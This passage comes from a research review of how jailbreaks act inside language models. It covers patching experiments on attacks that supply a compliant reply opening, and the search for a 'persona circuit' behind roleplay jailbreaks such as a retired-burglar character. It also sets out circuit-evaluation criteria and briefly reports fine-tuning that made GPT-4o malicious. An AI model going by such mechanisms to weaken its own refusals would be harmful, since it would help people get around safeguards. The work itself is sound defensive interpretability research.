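Kwon then replaced the residual stream at the start of the reply with its average over harmful prompts. Refusal returned to between 97% and 100%, depending on the layer. The average over harmless prompts restored refusal just as well, at all four layers tested and in a second model, Phi-3-mini, so the first result doesn't show that the attack had removed a harm signal from that position. Any activation from the end of a prompt seems to interrupt the supplied opening, after which the model falls back on refusing.

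A narrower edit did better against its control. Adding only a harm direction to the reply restored refusal on 48% of requests, compared with an average of 14% for 24 random directions of the same length. Individual random directions ranged from 0% to 60%, so testing only one could have made the harm direction look either highly specific or useless. On requests not used to compute the harm direction, it restored refusal on 42%, compared with 13% for the random directions.

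The most effective edit that passed its controls added the difference between the model's average activations early in a refusal and early in an attacked reply. This restored refusal on 74% of new requests, while adding a random vector of the same length restored none. The edit raised refusal of harmless requests only from 12% to 18%.

Kwon also tested which part of the reply matters. Adding the harm direction to the first half restored refusal on 42% of requests, about the same as adding it to the whole reply (41%). Adding it to the second half restored only 6%, even at double strength. Kwon corrected an earlier version of this test, which had included the supplied words in only one condition and so mixed the effect of position with the effect of those words.

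The base-model control changed the interpretation most. Kwon first blocked attention to the supplied words while the chat model wrote the beginning of its reply. Refusal rose from 3% to 24%, compared with 1% when Kwon blocked the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt. This could mean that the supplied words had been suppressing a safety mechanism.

Kwon then repeated the test on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has no safety training and so no learned refusal to suppress. Harmful content fell from 64% to 25%, but stayed at 64% in the control. In a base model with 7 billion parameters, it fell from 68% to 30%, and to 66% in the control. The attack therefore seems to work mostly through the ordinary tendency to continue a text, which fits Deng and colleagues' proposal that continuation competes with refusal.

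Safety training seems to affect what the model predicts once the compliant continuation breaks down. In the chat model, refusal words gained 24% of the probability that this continuation lost, compared with 3% in the base model.

Kwon searched for a compact refusal circuit but did not find one. Under a weaker version of the attack, the best single direction for separating refused requests from answered ones scored 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a probe that used the whole activation scored about 0.85. This suggests that the information is spread over many directions, though the test had only 70 requests.

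Removing the first attention layer, or all attention layers, reduced the refusal count to zero, but only because the model wrote nonsense. With all attention removed, it wrote the same nonsense for every prompt, harmful or harmless. An automatic count of non-refusals would have made this look like a complete success.

In a 14-billion-parameter model, a test on only 16 requests found that ablating one attention layer at a time substantially reduced refusal only at the first layer, where it also made the text less coherent. Kwon removed single heads or whole layers, but did not test selected groups of heads, MLP neurons or sparse features. In the 7-billion-parameter chat model, blocking attention to the supplied words reduced harmful content but did not clearly restore refusal. The results are good evidence against a refusal circuit that depends on any one head in these models. They are weaker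 evidence about roleplay, which changes the prompt and can therefore change how the model represents the request.

### A checklist for a trustworthy localisation

No study of roleplay has yet met all of these conditions. Chowdhury and colleagues come closest, but they searched for heads in only one model and with only one wrapper.

- Report the exact model, the prompts, the token positions, how the layers and heads are numbered, and what replaced the original activation.
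- Repeat the edit on many random components or directions of the same size, and also patch in activations from harmless prompts. An effect that appears in these controls too is probably general disruption.
- Choose the components on one set of requests and measure their effect on another, with no near-duplicates between the sets. Effects usually shrink on the second set, as they did for the heads in Llama's layer 15.
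- Patch in both directions, because the two tests can disagree.
- Measure refusals of harmless requests, both plain and inside the same wrapper, so that a model that refuses everything doesn't count as repaired.
- Read complete answers, and count broken or off-topic text separately from harmful compliance.
- Repeat the search in more than one model, and test what the heads do in each, since Deng and colleagues' safety heads seem to do different jobs in Llama 2 and Qwen2.5.

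## What would count as a persona-processing circuit?

A persona-processing circuit would be a set of connected components that turns the description of a character into the behaviour that goes with it. In a jailbreak, that behaviour includes answering a request the model would otherwise refuse. To identify such a circuit, researchers would need to show that the components work together and that they process personas specifically, rather than long prompts, fictional scenes or instructions in general.

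### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The usual tests for a circuit come from the best-known example. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced the 26 heads that GPT-2 small uses to complete the John and Mary sentence, then checked them in three ways. Each check runs some heads normally, replaces the outputs of others with averages, and measures the resulting score F. M is the whole model and C is the proposed circuit.

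Suppose F measures how far the retired-burglar persona lowers the refusal score on the shed request, and F is 6 points for the whole model. The persona acts along two routes. Head 1 passes information about the character to head 2, and head 3 passes the same information to head 4. Either route alone produces the full 6 points. Head 5 only tracks punctuation.

A circuit is faithful if it performs about as well alone as the whole model does, so that

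|F(M) − F(C)|

is small. Heads 1 and 2 pass easily, because their route produces all 6 points by itself. A researcher who stopped there would miss half of the mechanism.

Completeness is the test for missing parts. The researcher removes the same heads, K, from the circuit and from the whole model, and the two should still behave alike. For every choice of K,

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. With head 1 gone, the circuit of heads 1 and 2 produces 0 points, but the whole model still produces 6 through heads 3 and 4. The gap of 6 shows that the circuit is incomplete.

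Minimality is the test for unnecessary parts. For each head v in the circuit, there should be some set K that makes

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

large. In a circuit of all five heads, removing head 1 alone changes nothing, because the other route is still there. Once head 3 is gone, removing head 1 takes the score from 6 to 0, so head 1 belongs in the circuit. Head 5 makes no difference whatever else the researcher removes.

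| Proposed circuit | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads 1 and 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Heads 1 to 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Heads 1 to 5 | Yes | Yes | No |

The GPT-2 circuit did better on some of these tests than on others. It fell 0.46 short of the whole model's score of 3.56, reproducing 87% of the performance. Each head changed the score by at least 1% in some situation. Removing random subsets of heads, or whole groups with the same job, produced only small gaps between circuit and model. But when Wang and colleagues searched for the worst subsets, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full score. A smaller circuit without the backup heads was off by only 0.1 on faithfulness, so it would have looked better on that test alone.

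They also used the circuit to predict a mistake. Since it finds the right name by detecting which name appears twice, an extra sentence that repeats the right name should cause errors. When they added a sentence about Mary's good day to the middle of the John and Mary example, and made similar changes to other examples, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. The researchers concede that somebody could have thought of these sentences without the circuit. Still, a persona circuit ought to support predictions of this kind, such as which new characters would not affect refusal.

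### How far the score depends on the method

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, rescored the same GPT-2 circuit, changing only how they removed the rest of the model. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score. Replacing the removed outputs with outputs from another prompt instead of an average lowered it, and so did ignoring the token positions at which each head is supposed to act. The published score was 87%, but some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. The version that best matched the original hypothesis had a median score well over 100%, which means the circuit alone favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did.

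A circuit's percentage score even depends on whether you average before or after dividing. Suppose the model scores 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit scores 2 on both. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.5 = 80%, while averaging the two prompts' percentages, 50% and 200%, gives 125%. A circuit with a good average can also fit single prompts badly. Scores for the middle half of the GPT-2 prompts spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers scored tens of thousands of percent.

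Miller and colleagues then looked at tiny transformers that other researchers had compiled from a written program, so the true circuit is known. Earlier work had reported that automatic search methods missed part of it. The disputed connection carries only the positions of the tokens. Setting it to zero destroys that information, but swapping in its value from another prompt does not, because the positions are the same in every prompt. When Miller and colleagues defined the true circuit with the same kind of ablation as the search, all three methods recovered it perfectly. They conclude that the choice of ablation is part of the task's definition.

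The choice of replacement outputs affects what counts as a persona circuit. If a researcher replaces outputs with their average over many other characters, the model still has the information that it is playing a character, so the circuit only has to explain which one. If the average comes from prompts with no character, the circuit also has to include the parts that detect whether there is a role to play. Both comparisons are reasonable, so two teams could find different circuits without either being wrong.

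### Several circuits for one behaviour

A more basic worry is that a behaviour may not have one right circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained very small networks on logic tasks such as XOR, where the output is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Their example network has two hidden layers of three neurons, few enough to list every candidate circuit. Many different circuits reproduced its behaviour without error, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. They also started with candidate algorithms and looked for where each could fit in the network. More than one algorithm fitted perfectly, and one algorithm fitted in several places.

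Nobody can list every circuit in a large model, but there are reasons to expect the same problem there. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to one task. For example, if the contributions of 20 heads add up to at most 10 points, the heads form about a million subsets, so on average more than a thousand subsets fall in each interval of 0.01 points. If the model's decision doesn't depend on such small differences, all the subsets in an interval give the same answer. The proof shows that alternative circuits exist, but not that a normal search would find them.

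*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternative circuits were common in real models when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. Zero ablation and swapped activations also gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons. A roleplay wrapper often brings a model close to the border between refusing and answering, so a unique circuit may be particularly hard to find for jailbreaks.

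Choosing the most faithful candidate doesn't solve this. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran each of four automatic search methods 30 times on each of 14 tasks, producing 1,680 outputs. When two circuits of the same size came from the same method, the worse one sometimes had the higher faithfulness score. In one group of such pairs, choosing the more faithful circuit lowered performance on new data by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

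Some of the variation between circuits may be harmless. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites research in which different circuits implemented the same computation when only the statistics of the inputs changed. But in the paper's own analysis, varying seven defensible choices produced circuits that were not functionally interchangeable.

### Replies and benchmarks

The critics don't conclude that circuits are useless. Miller and colleagues ask researchers to state their procedure exactly and to test a circuit in the form they propose, ablating connections if it consists of connections. Méloux and colleagues discuss accepting several explanations if each predicts the model's behaviour or helps control it, but they also discuss stricter criteria and validation by complementary tests. Accepting several explanations may be enough for defending against jailbreaks, since any circuit whose repair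 stops roleplay attacks with new characters would be useful. It is less satisfying for someone who wants to say that the model has a persona circuit.

Other work has tried to make the search for circuits more reliable. Adding, removing or rewording a few examples can substantially change the circuit that is found, so *Certified Circuits* (2026) offers a method with stability guarantees. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compares ways of locating circuits on shared tasks and found that attribution methods and methods that learn which components to keep did best. It scores each method over a range of circuit sizes, so a method can't win by doing well at only one size. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition built on this benchmark, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly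 well.

These results are progress on finding the components that score well on a given test. However, the benchmark's circuit score is a faithfulness score, so it can also rank worse circuits above better ones.

### Extra requirements for a persona

A circuit could pass all three tests and still have little to do with personas. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits across unrelated tasks. Circuits made of whole components were consistent across examples, and ablating the recurring components did more damage than ablating a random set of the same size. But the circuits for different tasks consisted of largely the same MLP layers. Circuits made of individual neurons differed between tasks, but they also changed from example to example.

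A claim that a circuit processes personas therefore needs more than a random control. It also needs controls that change something else about the prompt. For the retired burglar, these could be a scenario with no assigned character, an instruction to write in short, gruff sentences, and an instruction to answer in a table. Components that matter just as much for the table probably help the model follow instructions in general.

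The effect should also carry over to new characters and new wordings, which is a harder test than new requests inside the same wrapper. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) searched for circuits on one version of the John and Mary task and scored them on others. One circuit found on sentences with two people scored 0.07 on those sentences, −0.41 on a version with filler text and −0.62 on one with three people. The first score is already close to zero, so the search had barely found a circuit in the first place. Other circuits in the same tests did better on a new version than on the one they were found on.

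Finally, researchers must test the connections. Neuronpedia, a platform for exploring sparse features, describes attribution graphs as offering circuit hypotheses that researchers can check with interventions. An arrow in a graph counts as tested only when blocking that route changes the behaviour and blocking comparable routes does not. Models' reuse of components complicates this work. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews growing evidence that different tasks share circuit components, so a persona circuit might consist mostly of components that also serve other tasks. In that case, only the connections would be specific to it.

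### How the existing candidates score

In the table, "unclear" means either that the published results are relevant to a test but don't settle it, or that the published summary gives too little detail to tell.

| Candidate | Faithful | Complete | Minimal | Specific to personas | New personas or wordings | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario heads (Chowdhury and colleagues) | Not run | Not run | Partly | Failed | Failed | Failed |
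| Response-instruction components (Chowdhury and colleagues) | Not run | Not run | Partly | Failed | Not run | Failed |
| Style heads (Izawa and colleagues) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Failed | Partly | Unclear |
| Three-stage account (*Tracing the Persona Circuit*) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Persona subgraphs (Murugan) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Partly | Partly | Unclear |
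| Preschool graph (Kauvar) | Not run | Not run | Not run | Partly | Not run | Partly |

The scenario heads and the response-instruction components have the best causal evidence, but Chowdhury and colleagues never kept only those components and averaged out the rest of the model. Their best evidence on minimality is that each selected head had an effect on its own. On 32 requests, the three scenario heads in layer 15 separately lowered harmful compliance by 46.9, 31.2 and 18.8 percentage points, and the three instruction heads in layer 12 lowered it by 34.4, 31.2 and 28.1.

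It is doubtful that the selected heads form a complete circuit. In the search on 128 requests, replacing the whole attention output of layer 10, 12 or 14 with its value from a prompt without the scenario lowered harmful compliance by 20.3 to 23.4 points. These layers come before layer 15, so they might act through the selected heads, but nobody has tested that.

Both sets fail on persona specificity because the prompts used to find them contained no persona. The study does not claim that they are specific to personas. It did find one effect of the persona in the same part of the network. Copying the attention output of layer 15 from a prompt with the persona into one without it raised harmful compliance by 9.3 points, although the reverse replacement changed it by only 0.4 points.

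The style heads fail for a different reason. Izawa and colleagues describe them as mainly adjusting style, with little effect on facts or on following instructions. The heads get a "partly" for generalisation because they carry over to six traits and to questions that weren't used to find them. Steering the heads and zeroing them both change the trait, but neither edit tests whether the heads are enough on their own.

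The subgraphs and the preschool graph partly qualify because they compare one persona with another. Murugan found that the feature overlap between two personas ranged from 15.9% to 27.1%, though subject matter could explain some of the differences. Kauvar compared the preschooler with a graduate student and tested parts of the proposed path by amplifying two of the graph's features, but the graph describes only one prompt. The lay summary of *Tracing the Persona Circuit* doesn't describe how the researchers tested the three stages.

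*Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* (2026) uses a few hundred to a few thousand examples for each persona to choose which of the model's weights to keep, and sets the rest to zero. It chooses them to make in-character answers as probable as possible while keeping the network sparse. This comes closer to a faithfulness test than steering does, because it removes everything outside the subnetwork. But the method could still select a subnetwork that produces in-character answers by a different mechanism from the one the intact model uses.

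### A decisive experiment

A better test would look for persona components in cases where refusal plays no part, then check whether the same components explain the drop in refusal. It needs four kinds of prompt, each pairing a harmful or benign request with a character who should or should not weaken refusal. All four should use the same scenario and response instructions.

1. Write about 20 pairs of characters, matched for length, tone and subject, in which one would plausibly share the information and the other would not. The retired burglar and a retired police officer are one such pair. Keep only pairs that come across equally clearly in benign answers but change refusal by different amounts. Lu and colleagues screened their traits in a similar way, using a judge's 100-point score to drop traits that their prompts did not reliably bring out.
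2. Using benign requests and half of the pairs, patch activations between the two characters and look for components that change who seems to be speaking. Characters of equal length let the researcher patch at the persona's own tokens as well as at the end of the prompt. Call the result the persona components.
3. Using harmful requests and their benign twins without any persona, find the components that produce ordinary refusal.
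4. Ablate each set, and random sets of the same size, on new requests and the remaining characters.

If personas and refusal have separate machinery that interacts, the results should show a double dissociation. Neuropsychologists use this pattern to distinguish two abilities when one patient loses the first but keeps the second, and another patient shows the reverse.

| Components ablated | Character comes through in benign answers | Model refuses plain harmful requests | Permissive characters lower refusal |
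|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Persona components | No | Yes | No |
| Refusal components | Yes | No | Little refusal left to lower |
| Random components | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last column should report a measure that separates the persona's effect from a general change in willingness to refuse. This is the refusal rate on harmful requests under the strict character minus the rate under the permissive one, minus the same difference for benign requests. If the model refuses 90% of harmful requests under the strict character and 30% under the permissive one, and 6% and 2% of benign requests, the effect is (90 − 30) − (6 − 2) = 56 points. If ablating the persona components changed the four rates to 86%, 78%, 4% and 4%, the effect would fall to 8 points. With 300 independent requests, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points, so this fall would be easy to detect.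 Harmful compliance needs the same calculation, because a character can suppress refusals without making the model give useful harmful help.

The pattern in the table is not enough to establish a shared circuit. The persona components would also have to work for the unseen characters, leave the model's response to the control instructions about style and tables intact, and pass the tests for faithfulness, completeness and minimality with the ablation stated in advance. Blocking the connections from the persona components to the refusal components should also restore refusal while the model still speaks as the burglar.

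The experiment might instead find a persona direction without a circuit. Removing one direction from the residual stream would undo the effect of new characters, but removing any small set of components would not. The search might return different heads for each character, or the effect might shrink gradually as the researcher ablates more of the network. Existing results on the Assistant Axis and on compliant personas fit this outcome because they identify directions but not the components that write them.

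If the persona components mattered just as much for the gruff style, the table or the scenario, there would be no evidence that the model processes a character differently from other instructions.

It is also quite possible that ablating the persona components would remove the burglar's voice but leave refusal as low as before. This would suggest that the persona text affects refusal by a separate route, perhaps by implying permission to answer. The style heads give some reason to expect this, because they controlled humour better than they did harmful traits. Failing to find any persona components would be weaker evidence, even after ablating groups of heads, because backup components can hide an effect.

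### Frontier and reasoning models

The results from commercial models fall well short of this experiment. Kauvar's graph comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* compared sparse features in GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning that made the model malicious on unrelated prompts. It found several "misaligned persona" features, including one for a toxic persona. The same kind of misalignment appeared after reinforcement learning on reasoning models. This is evidence that developers can find persona-like features in a large commercial model, but the persona came from training rather than a prompt, and identifying features does not establish a circuit. Both models are also well behind the leading models of late 2026.

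Chowdhury and colleagues also tested a larger Llama and Qwen3 with reasoning turned on, but did not search them for components. In a reasoning model, a search at the assistant-start tokens could miss any effect the persona has during the reasoning. There may also be more pathways to find. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites earlier work on Llama-2 7B in which several parallel pathways wrote the answer during step-by-step reasoning.

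The experiment would need one more step for models that write out their reasoning before answering. The researcher would swap the reasoning written under the burglar persona with the reasoning written under the police officer persona, while leaving the personas in the prompts unchanged. If refusal followed the reasoning text, the persona would be acting mainly through what the model writes, and patching the prompt alone would understate its effect. If refusal followed the persona in the prompt, researchers could search for components much as they would in a model that answers directly.
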